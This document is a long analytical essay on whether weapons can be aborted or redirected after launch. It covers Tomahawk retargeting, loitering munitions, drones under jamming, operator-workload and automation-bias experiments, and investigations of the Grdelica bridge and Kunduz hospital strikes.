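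The IDF has an interest in both kinds of account. TheBlaze observed that the military was filming its actions while it faced a possible United Nations investigation. The finding that the Rafah munition could no longer be diverted likewise supported the decision to close the case without a criminal investigation. The rights group Adalah objected in *Israeli military refuses to investigate attack near UNRWA School in Rafah* that the Military Advocate General had not asked the organisations that complained for photographs or further information. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees that ran the school, said in its *ON THE RECORD RESPONSE TO THE IDF CLOSING THE CRIMINAL INVESTIGATION* (2016) that it had had no opportunity to review the evidence. An outsider would need the weapon's flight data to check whether it could still have been diverted.

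### Weapons with a two-way link

The Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that US warships and submarines fire at targets on land, was at first a fire-and-forget weapon. *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management* (LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 1995) describes plans for a version that would report its condition in flight and send a single picture from its seeker near the end of its flight. An operator could redirect the missile to a different target. The navy hoped to have this version by about 2000.

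The purpose was to use missiles efficiently. If the first missile destroyed a target, the operator could send the second one elsewhere, and if a missile failed, another could take its place. The engineers' prototype display reflected this by marking a missile green if it was performing normally, blue if it had reached its target, and yellow or red if something had departed from the plan. The operator needed to act only on yellow or red. The display would presumably have kept showing green for a missile that was performing normally, even if the building it was flying towards had since become a clinic.

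The Block IV Tomahawk missile entered service in September 2004. It can receive several kinds of message that change its mission in flight (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018, *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet*). Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*, based on the manufacturer's announcement, describes a later test in which a destroyer launched one missile on a range off California. The missile took a photograph, sent it to headquarters by satellite and circled until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point, which it hit. The controllers were also directing several computer-simulated missiles.

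The test showed that an order sent from halfway around the world could redirect a real missile in flight. However, the change was planned and sent the missile to another target, while an abort also requires a harmless place to send it. If controllers had picked such a place before launch, they could use the same kind of message. Otherwise, they would have to find an empty spot while the missile circled, which is still far easier than finding one in the ten seconds a Hellfire crew might have.

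On such a long flight, new information about the target is usually the limiting factor. Druce and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the programme office had spent a decade on experiments to make full use of the missile's network connection, with recent work on moving targets and ships. Such experiments have to include whoever finds and tracks the target, because the missile's radio cannot detect that a ship has turned. A sensor aircraft, for example, might have to supply the ship's position.

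Information about a fixed target may still need updating after launch. When a Tomahawk hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, its coordinates reportedly came from outdated intelligence, according to Air Force Times. A data link can't correct that kind of error unless someone notices it. The link would be more useful if planners assigned someone to recheck each target during the flight, perhaps against new satellite images or public records. That person would need enough time for each target, which is hard to provide when hundreds of missiles are in the air on the first night of a war.

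New intelligence does sometimes arrive in time. In 2021 Major General Aharon Haliwa, head of the IDF's operations directorate, said the military had fired five of its most advanced missiles at a site in Gaza, then diverted them to the sea in mid-flight because new intelligence made it unclear whether any combatants were there. He told the story at a ceremony for a new military spokesman, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel did everything possible to avoid civilian casualties in Gaza* (2021). His quoted remarks do not identify the missiles or explain how they were controlled. If the account is accurate, it is a strong example of a late abort, because the warning came from intelligence reports and not from a camera already pointed at the target. The sea was also a large, nearby place to send the missiles.

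Air-defence systems have an advantage here because their radars keep tracking the target after launch, so new information arrives without anyone having to request it. In July 2018 Israel's David's Sling system fired two interceptors at Syrian missiles that seemed likely to land in Israel. As the missiles flew on, the system recalculated their paths and found that they would come down in Syria. CSIS reports that the interceptors were then ordered to self-destruct. One did, but the other came down in Syria after the order, according to a report two days later.

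### Loitering munitions that can break off a dive

Some loitering munitions have a "wave-off" function, which lets an operator cancel the final dive. The munition climbs away and resumes circling, so the operator can still use it to attack later, unlike a Hellfire that has been shifted cold. AeroVironment advertises this function for its small Switchblade, and Israel Aerospace Industries describes a similar ability to abort and attack again for its larger Harop.

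Less doubt is enough to justify an abort when the munition can make another attempt. If a wave-off leaves a 90% chance of hitting the right target a few minutes later, the earlier threshold of 10% falls to about 1%. An operator can therefore break off on a slight doubt while the munition has plenty of flight time left. The threshold rises again as flight time runs out or the target prepares to leave.

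A wave-off also needs height, because every diving weapon has some height below which it can no longer pull out. As an invented example, suppose a munition dives at 45 degrees and 40 metres per second, and can pull up at 20 metres per second squared. Pulling out takes about 23 metres of height. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to see the problem, react and send the command, the munition drops another 42 metres. If someone appears less than about 2.3 seconds before impact, the operator therefore can't abort in time, even with a perfect link.

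The manufacturers' descriptions don't show how often operators use the wave-off or how well it works when the picture is poor or the enemy is jamming the link.

### Missiles that apply their own abort criteria

When no operator can communicate with a missile, its software may still stop the attack. The Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that Britain and France developed, is the usual example. Near its target, it climbs and compares the view from an infrared camera with a stored picture. According to descriptions of the missile, if it cannot find a match and the risk of collateral damage is high, it flies to a crash point that planners chose beforehand.

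The crash point is a plausible design, since the missile already has to compare the two images to hit its target. But the claim appears mostly in second-hand descriptions. It is reasonable to treat the crash point as a likely feature, but not to assume that anyone has shown how reliably the missile uses it in combat.

A rule of this kind guards against navigation errors and strikes on the wrong building, but it does little to protect people who have moved into the intended one. A barracks that has become a school may look the same from above, so the missile would register a match and continue. Smoke or damage from an earlier strike could cause the opposite error by making a valid target unrecognisable. The crash point can also become outdated. A field that was empty when planners chose it may hold a camp of displaced families a month later, and the rule does not require the missile to check.

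The rule also depends on the software's confidence estimates being accurate. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, Major General Daniel Simpson said in remarks quoted by Air Force Times. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If designers had set the program to abort whenever its confidence fell below 80%, it would have continued with most of its mistakes. An onboard abort criterion is therefore safer when it depends on something simple to measure, as the Harpy's response to a radar going silent does.

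### Weapons with no channel at all

Crews cannot recall or redirect an ordinary artillery shell or an unguided bomb after launch. The same is usually true of bombs that steer by satellite navigation or inertial sensors, even very accurate ones, because the crew programs the point of impact before release. Crews mostly use these guided bombs against fixed targets such as buildings, but people may enter or leave a building while the bomb is falling.

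On 8 July 2014, Israel bombed the Kaware family's house in Khan Yunis. According to the IDF's *MAG Corps Press Release (Update 2 Dec 2014)* (2014), the IDF warned the residents by telephone, hit the roof with a warning projectile and kept the house under continuous aerial surveillance. The release says the IDF dropped the bomb after the residents left, then saw people returning, but there was "no technical possibility to divert the bomb". The attack reportedly killed eight civilians. The Independent, reporting on what appears to be the same strike, quoted a senior air force officer as telling the newspaper *Haaretz* that "the munition was in the air and could not be diverted."

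In this case the observers had the information, and somebody presumably had the authority to act on it. A better camera or a faster decision after release would not have helped, because the weapon could not be steered. Before release, the forces might have reduced the risk by choosing a steerable weapon or waiting longer to see whether the residents would come back. The MAG found no fault in the forces' conduct but recommended examining the procedures for such strikes to see whether the risk could be reduced.

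### Jamming, lock-on and fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming and efforts to counter it have pushed the design of small attack drones in two directions, with opposite effects on the ability to abort an attack. A pilot usually flies such a drone by watching live video from its nose. The radio link tends to fail near the target, where vehicles and trenches have their own jammers and the drone flies so low that hills and buildings block the signal. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video when the drone is close enough for the camera to reveal a mistake.

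One response to jamming is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way. If the link drops, the drone therefore continues toward the target by default. A drone that locks on 400 metres away and flies at 25 metres per second takes 16 seconds to arrive. In that time a soldier could raise his hands, or a civilian could run to help him, and without the link the pilot could neither see this nor respond. The drone is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, but in a jammed area the pilot's last chance to stop it is at lock-on.

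The other solution is a fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries video back and the pilot's commands forward. Radio jamming cannot affect the fibre, and the pilot keeps a clear picture down to the last metres. Russian and Ukrainian units adopted these drones to hit more targets, but the fibre also lets the pilot turn the drone away. However, the spool is heavy, and the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. If it breaks late in a dive, the pilot loses control of the drone, just as when a radio link is jammed.

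Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told *Military Times* in March 2026 that the operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that the publication spoke to also said that a person makes the final strike decision. Matviyuk gave a technical reason for caution as well, saying that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

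These statements concern the decision to strike, not whether an operator can cancel the strike after lock-on. That depends on the software and on whether the link still works. A company could truthfully advertise that a person approves every attack and that its drone completes the attack under jamming, yet nobody would be able to stop that drone in the final stretch. Matviyuk expects operators to do less over time, and his company is working on more autonomy.

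Manufacturers have reasons to emphasise both human approval, which reassures foreign governments and donors, and resistance to jamming, which sells drones to units at the front. Ukraine's government awards those units points for hits that they confirm on video, and they can exchange the points for more equipment. They therefore have good reason to save the recording of a hit, but much less reason to save one of a dive that the pilot called off.

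## Experiments on operators who must redirect or stop weapons

Simulators can supply some of the evidence that combat recordings lack. Some of the work closest to a real abort began when the US Navy was about to receive a two-way link to its Tomahawk missiles. Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, and Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia tested how many missiles in flight one person could manage.

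### Redirecting 8, 12 or 16 missiles

The participants were 42 US Navy personnel, who each used two screens. One showed a map of the missiles and targets, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other showed a chat window and a "decision matrix", a table of the missiles that could still change target and the options for each. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. When an urgent target emerged, they had to pick a missile for it under rules set beforehand, while answering questions in the chat window.

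With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures. They also had poorer situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Performance also fell once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Planners can use this as a second rule of thumb that doesn't depend on the number of missiles.

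The finding on situation awareness is less certain than the others. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, described what appears to be the same experiment and reported no significant change in situation awareness as workload varied. She suspected that her questions were not sensitive enough to detect a change.

A second test also did not confirm the earlier estimates of how many missiles one person can manage. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave the same numbers of missiles to 42 University of Virginia students, some with the decision matrix and some without. The matrix helped, but it is unclear why the results did not confirm the estimates. Students may have approached the task differently from sailors, and the limit may depend on the display as much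 as on the person. The estimates may still be right, since differences between individuals can hide a real effect in a sample of this size. A navy that used this evidence to set a limit of 12 missiles per operator would be guessing whether the limit suited any other display or crew.

Redirecting a missile uses several of the same steps as aborting one, but the simulator announced each urgent target, and operators never had to question the target a missile was already flying towards. Having to do so in an abort could make 12 missiles too many for an operator to handle. But if planners have already chosen a safe place for each missile, the operator doesn't have to compare 16 missiles to abort one, and aborting may be quicker than assigning a new target.

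### Messages that distract from the missiles

In an experiment by Cummings, many participants unexpectedly answered every question in a chat window before they turned to an urgent target, even though the trainers had repeatedly told them that redirecting missiles came first and these questions came last. A typical question was how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time. Other messages contained routine information, reports from the missiles, or requests for action. Navy ships already relied on chat in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a warning about a target could easily arrive that way.

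Cummings labelled participants "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the alert for an urgent target. Chatty participants scored lower on the speed and accuracy of their decisions, but the correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores. She called the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it before the experiment. The correlation also can't show that chatting caused the lower scores, because participants who were already struggling may have turned to the easier task of answering messages.

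Ten seconds is a third of the 30-second flight in the earlier timeline, but it would matter little for a cruise missile with an hour left to fly. Cummings suggested software that would hold messages until the operator was between tasks. This would help with routine questions but could be disastrous for an abort warning, which has to interrupt the operator. The software would therefore need to distinguish warnings from routine questions, or the sender would need a separate channel only for warnings.

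### How waiting limits the number of vehicles

A message can also wait because the operator is busy with another weapon, or because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built these delays into a formula for the number of vehicles one person can control. The older formula, devised for ground robots, was

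capacity = N/I + 1

where N is the time a vehicle can safely go without attention and I is the time the operator needs to deal with it. The 1 stands for the vehicle she is dealing with now. This assumes that she turns to each vehicle the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle waits in a queue behind others (Q) and the time during which it needs help but she has not realised it (U):

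capacity = N/(I + Q + U) + 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone can fly unattended for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of the operator's time.

| Case | I (s) | Q (s) | U (s) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 60 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Waiting included | 60 | 30 | 90 | 4.3 |
| Faster controls | 30 | 30 | 90 | 5 |
| Faster noticing | 60 | 30 | 30 | 6 |

Two minutes of waiting reduce the number of drones one operator can handle from 11 to four. Halving the time she needs at the controls raises it only to five, while a display that helps her notice problems a minute sooner raises it to six. The formula gives an upper limit, so these numbers are optimistic.

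Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays with 12 participants, nine of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Most of the delay occurred because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. In a half-hour session, drones waited an average of about 264 seconds for this reason, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problems and 35 seconds in queues. Including these delays reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so the times in seconds do not apply to a real mission.

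The formula suits a drone that only performs less well while it waits. An abort has a deadline, and an average can hide the fact that it was missed. In the table's second case, the operator can supervise four drones, but a drone with a problem waits two minutes before she starts to deal with it. If the problem is a civilian beside the target and the weapon will hit in 30 seconds, she would start too late, so her capacity for aborts is effectively zero. A commander planning for aborts should compare Q and U with the time left before impact rather than rely on the capacity figure.

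### Cancelled targets that operators still attacked

The same experiment included something close to an abort order. During each session, headquarters removed some targets from the attack plan, and the operator had to make sure no drone fired on them. The operator learned of these removals through a red, high-priority chat message with a sound alert. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, counted how often a drone attacked a cancelled target.

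This error occurred once in the quieter sessions, which had seven unexpected events each, and seven times in the busier ones, which had 13. Each of the 12 participants nominally had two chances to make it in the quieter session and three in the busier one, for totals of 24 and 36, so the failure rates would be about 4% and 19%. The true rates are uncertain because a participant whose drone never reached a cancelled target could not make the error. The difference was still statistically significant, and these failures occurred before release, when an operator normally has the most time to stop.

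Participants used one of four versions of the software. In the manual version they armed and fired the weapons themselves, and two intermediate versions added a timeline or advice. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this in the 30 seconds beforehand, as with an operator-supervised weapon. This version produced the best results on several measures, but its users attacked more cancelled targets than users of the two intermediate versions.

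Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, took this as a sign of automation bias. They thought participants had let the computer fire without checking its plan against the latest orders, and they advised against veto systems where a mistaken release would have serious consequences. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only three people used each version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Users of the manual version also made more of these errors than users of the intermediate ones, even though they had to fire each weapon themselves. Overload better explains the errors in both the manual and veto versions, since users of those versions were also the slowest to answer questions in the chat window, a sign that they had little attention to spare.

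Overloaded operators coped in different ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. Cummings and Mitchell judged the narrower focus more successful, which is right if the aim is to hit targets on time. But a narrow focus would be dangerous with veto software, because the drones the operator wasn't watching would still fire.

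In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues simulated a search for mobile targets in which the operator had to confirm that a target was hostile and approve each weapon release. Operators who guided the planning software improved the results by up to 50%, but not significantly on tasks that required precise and rapid calculation. Working out which empty field a missile can still reach is such a task, so it might make sense for software to keep a safe spot ready while a person decides whether to divert the missile there.

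### Stopping a movement and deciding whether to shoot

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how quickly a person can stop an action. A participant presses a key as fast as she can whenever an arrow appears, but sometimes a tone after the arrow signals that she should not press. The experimenter varies the delay before the tone until she succeeds in stopping half the time. If she normally presses after 500 milliseconds and can stop half the time when the tone comes 280 milliseconds after the arrow, stopping takes her about 220 milliseconds. Healthy young adults typically need between 200 and 250 milliseconds.

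This is under 2% of the 15 seconds that the abort took in the earlier timeline. A crew member whose finger is already moving when someone calls "abort" may fail to stop in time for this reason, but once the missile is in flight, physical reaction time is a minor part of the delay. The task also overstates human performance, because the participant expects the tone, knows what it means and has nothing else to do. The result is a minimum stopping time and a poor guide to how long a crew will need.

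In shoot/don't-shoot studies, participants must also recognise what a figure is holding. Typically, the figure appears on a screen with a gun or a harmless object such as a telephone, and the participant has about a second to decide whether to shoot. People make more mistakes when the deadline is shorter. However, the picture usually stays the same after the choice, so these studies test the first decision but not the ability to reverse it. To study aborts, an experimenter would have to let the participant decide to shoot and then show the figure dropping the gun.

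Newer experiments add AI. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran simulated battlefield scenarios in which participants chose whether to shoot. Their paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, concerns software that detects, tracks and labels items on a screen. The researchers noted little evidence for the common assumption that such labels reduce mistakes. Related Australian simulations suggest that people do not always consider what an AI aid shows them. If so, a label that changed to "civilian" after an attack began might not affect the person watching.

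### Changing an identification after late advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants received advice after they had already made a decision, as happens when information arrives late in an attack. They saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and identified it as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, and they described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

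In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each completed ten rounds. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The 702 were part of a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn surveyed in 2022 and reported on in 2024. In the full sample, reliance on AI varied with experience in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident.

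The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. The paper gives two sets of rates, 14% against 23% and 6.5% against 11.6%, and in both the cadets' rate is about three-fifths of the public's. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The description of the testing had almost no effect on the public. In the easier rounds, where the picture was enough to settle the answer, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

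Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the AI more appropriately, and they suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that the cadets were better at the task, which gave them less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets also took part three years later, after AI tools had become much more common, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

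Operators who are reluctant to change their minds can keep a false warning from stopping a lawful attack, but they can also ignore a true warning. The experiment's overall rates combine changes from enemy to friendly, which would stop an attack, with changes from friendly to enemy, which would start one. People may resist one kind of change more than the other, particularly after they have fired, but in the experiment nobody had fired and no weapon was in flight.

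### Experiments with AI targeting aids

The best recent evidence on present targeting software comes from *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of an AI system that an armed force uses to recommend targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). That sample is far larger than those in the missile or drone simulations, and the participants belonged to an armed force that uses such systems.

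In a study described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which critics often use to explain crews' trust in the Patriot missile system. The opposite tendency, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, is called algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

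These results should carry more weight than the 12-person drone experiment on whether soldiers automatically accept an AI's targets. They are also consistent with a review of other research, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). It reports that much of the evidence for automation bias came from paid online workers with no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. The reviewers suspect that many participants had no incentive to check the machine.

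The Israeli and West Point experiments do not show that soldiers would stop an attack in time. Kahn and colleagues explain that automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The experiments gave participants a recommendation and asked for an answer, so they tested the first kind of error. A failed abort is more likely to be the second kind, in which the screen shows a normal attack, nobody asks the operator anything, and the missile continues. Participants in the drone experiment could miss something in this way, and some did.

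Algorithm aversion could also make soldiers less likely to abort a strike. If they distrust an AI that recommends a strike, they may equally distrust one that warns of a civilian near the target, and carry on. Or they may accept the warning readily because holding fire feels safer. The Israeli experiments concerned approval of strikes, so they don't show which response is more likely. More detailed information removed the reluctance to approve strikes, which is an improvement only if the AI's recommendation is right.

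Experience with an aid may also affect how people use it. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of automation bias with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Users may stop checking an aid that has been right 98% of the time for six months. An experiment cannot reproduce this if participants use the aid for only 15 minutes and get wrong advice in many of the trials.

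### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies tested whether trained crews could stop a weapon already in flight when given a late reason to do so. An experiment of this kind would test late aborts much more directly than studies of retargeting or target approval do. One may already exist, possibly among the classified results of military training. In such an experiment, crews would fly ordinary simulated missions, most of which would need no abort. In a few, a civilian would appear or a warning would arrive 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds before impact. The researchers would record whether the crew noticed, when they gave the order, where the weapon landed and how many valid attacks they stopped.

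The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crews who abort in time in 80% of cases and crews who do so in 60%, researchers would need about 80 attempts under each condition, even if every attempt were independent. Testing four warning times, each with a good link and a poor one, would take about 640 attempts. The need to abort must be rare enough to surprise the crews, so if it arose in perhaps one mission in ten, the experiment would require about 6,400 simulated attacks. Forces that already train crews in simulators could spread these over a year of ordinary exercises, at little extra cost beyond record-keeping.

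## Investigations of strikes on ground targets

Real strikes have involved the late surprises that the experiments lacked, and investigators have timed some of them to the minute or even the second. In strikes on a railway bridge in Serbia, a hospital in Kunduz and a courtyard in Kabul, signs of civilians appeared while the crew could still have held at least some of its fire. In a fourth strike, on a school in Iran, signs of civilians had reportedly been on file for years.

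### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American crew attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge. NATO considered the bridge part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. At about 11.40 a.m. a five-carriage passenger train came onto the bridge while the first bomb was in the air, and the bomb cut the second coach in half. A second bomb then hit other parts of the train. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, put the death toll at ten or more. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives 20.

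A crew member was guiding the bomb from many miles away, watching its target on a roughly five-inch screen. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told reporters the next day that the man had been staring at his aim point when the train appeared "with less than a second to go". Clark said the crew member could not dump the bomb by then because it was locked and going into the target.

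Clark also played the video, which seemed to support his account. Months later a German newspaper, the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, reported that NATO had shown it at three times normal speed. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* pointed out that this strengthened the impression that nobody could have avoided the train. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said analysts sped up the tape because they had so much to review each day. That explains why a fast copy existed, but not why NATO showed it to reporters as evidence of how little time the crew had.

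The train's driver, Goran Mikić, put his speed at the prescribed 65 kilometres an hour, or 18 metres a second, according to *JAW*, an article in the Serbian magazine *Vreme*. At triple speed, such a train appears to travel at 195 kilometres an hour, and seven seconds of warning shrink to just over two.

Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical study of the footage, concluded that the crew had considerably longer to react than NATO suggested and that they hit the train on purpose. The committee rejected the claim that the strike was deliberate, because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only after the bomb was released. It thought that even if Wenz was right about the reaction time, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, in a fast aircraft and with other tasks to attend to.

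Seven seconds of warning might just have been enough. Suppose he needed three seconds to recognise the train and decide, and the bomb could accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example. In the remaining four seconds the bomb would have moved 80 metres, probably enough to miss the train, though perhaps not enough to spare the passengers all of the blast. With one second of warning, even if he had reacted instantly, it would have moved only five metres. But with seven seconds left, the train was still about 125 metres from the point of impact, and the bridge being targeted was only about 50 metres long. The train would have been small and near the edge of the small picture, if it was visible at all.

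The committee also noticed that the aim point dropped by a couple of feet in the last few seconds. If the operator moved it himself, he could still steer the bomb, and by "locked" Clark may have meant that there was too little time, not that steering was technically impossible. But automatic tracking could also have caused the shift.

In the first attack, then, the in-flight window lasted a few seconds at most, and the crew lacked early information. The camera showed the bridge but not the railway line leading to it. A minute before impact, the train was about a kilometre away, and an observer with a wider view could have seen it and told the crew to wait.

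The second bomb is much harder to excuse. By Clark's account, the crew knew they had hit a train and not the bridge. The man guiding the bomb "believed he still had to accomplish his mission", so the aircraft circled back and he aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the one where the train had entered. The first hit had pushed the train forward, and smoke and cloud hid the target as the second bomb approached. Vreme quoted a witness who remembered perhaps five minutes between two of the strikes, but this witness counted at least three rockets, while the committee counted two bombs.

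Even one minute would have been ample time to decide not to release a second bomb. The crew had the information and could have held fire. They seem to have had no criterion that made a burning train a reason to stop, and no instruction to wait from the base at Aviano in Italy. Choosing the far end of the bridge was a weak attempt to avoid the train, since the whole bridge was 50 metres long and smoke hid most of it.

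The crew had a reason to continue, because the bridge was still standing and leaving would have meant coming back through Yugoslav air defences on another day. But the bridge would not move, so waiting would have given up only a small part of the strike's value, and there were people in the wrecked coaches. Committee members disagreed about whether the second attack showed recklessness but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. They had little basis for judging what the crew knew or thought between the two bombs, because they worked entirely from documents, many of them public, and NATO had answered their detailed questions with a general reply.

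### The calls from the Kunduz hospital

The passengers at Grdelica had no way to warn anyone. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had telephone numbers for the relevant headquarters when an American aircraft attacked its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, and began calling them 11 minutes into the attack.

In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), General John Campbell, then the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, traced how the crew of an AC-130 gunship came to fire on the wrong building. An AC-130 circles a target and can keep firing at it. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency, so the crew had no normal briefing and no list of protected sites. In flight its electronics failed, and it could no longer send video or e-mail. Near Kunduz the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles out,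 where some of the targeting systems were less accurate.

A ground controller then gave the crew the correct coordinates of their target, a former intelligence headquarters that Afghan forces believed insurgents were occupying. From that distance, the coordinates led the crew to an open field. They looked for the closest large building and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had been given.

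The gunship's crew could have realised that the hospital was the wrong target. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but by then the crew trusted the verbal description of the target more than the grid coordinates. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital. MSF (2015) adds that it was one of the few buildings in the city with full electric power that night. American investigators replied that it had no recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see in the dark.

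The table combines Campbell's account with the log of calls and text messages that MSF published. Resolute Support was the NATO mission in Afghanistan.

| Time (a.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2:07 | Crew sends headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building it is about to attack | Campbell |
| 2:08 | Firing begins | Campbell |
| 2:19 | MSF in Kabul calls Resolute Support | MSF |
| 2:20 | A special operations officer at Bagram takes a call from MSF | Campbell |
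| 2:32 | MSF in New York calls the Department of Defense in Washington | MSF |
| 2:37 | US commanders realise the mistake | Campbell |
| 2:52 | Resolute Support texts MSF: "I still do not know what happened" | MSF |
| 3:13 | MSF in Kabul texts a UN liaison office that the firing has stopped | MSF |

By American figures, the warning took 17 to 19 minutes to reach someone who could stop the aircraft. The longer figure comes from CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, according to which the calls started at about 2:19 and the special forces commander on the ground halted the strike at about 2:38. On that timeline, roughly three-fifths of the firing came after the first call.

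In Campbell's version, the gunship had already ceased firing when the commanders understood at 2:37 what was happening. If that is right, the warning did not stop the attack, which ended only because the crew had finished.

MSF disputes the length of the attack. Its staff remembered the strikes lasting about an hour to an hour and a quarter and ending between 3:00 and 3:15, which would make the delay at least 40 minutes. The log is good evidence of when people called and what they wrote, but weaker evidence of when the shooting stopped, since the callers were in Kabul and New York. At 3:14 the New York office was still telephoning Washington about continuing strikes, a minute after Kabul had reported that they were over. At 2:59, though, when MSF insisted that the strikes stop, someone at Resolute Support promised to do his best. That reply would be odd 20 minutes after the strikes had ended,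 unless nobody had told him. A record of the rounds the gunship fired would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

Whichever times are right, there was nearly half an hour or more in which the strike could have been stopped between shots, but the people who knew the hospital was being hit had no channel to the people who were shooting. The warning went through several levels of command, and at first nobody who received it knew whose weapons were hitting the hospital. If an officer had asked the gunship's crew whether they were firing on a hospital, they would have answered no in good faith. To find the error, somebody had to compare the hospital's location with the location the crew was firing on.

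Headquarters had the information it needed to identify the target as the hospital. It had received the target's coordinates a minute before the first shot, and it had access to the no-strike list, which correctly included the hospital. MSF had also e-mailed the hospital's location to American and Afghan authorities again four days earlier. Nobody matched the target's coordinates to the hospital's, either at 2:07 or when the telephone rang at 2:20. The broken video link made this harder, but the crew had just transmitted the coordinates, so headquarters probably had at least one working way to reach the crew.

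A faster response was to stop first and work out the details later, as an artillery crew does on hearing "check firing". An officer at Bagram could have told every aircraft over Kunduz to hold fire and read back its target's position. The objection that an unnecessary pause could have killed troops on the ground rests on headquarters' belief that they needed the gunship for their immediate protection, which was also wrong. The American commander was in a police compound out of sight of both buildings, and the crew had seen nobody shooting from the one they were hitting. In a statement from Doctors Without Borders (MSF), Meinie Nicolai, president of its Belgian section, called it "incomprehensible" that nobody called off the attack in those circumstances.

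Campbell's investigators found that the ground commander lacked the authority to direct the attack in the circumstances. According to the later summary, he could still halt it. The distinction makes sense, because an officer who exceeds his authority by ordering fire should still be able to stop it.

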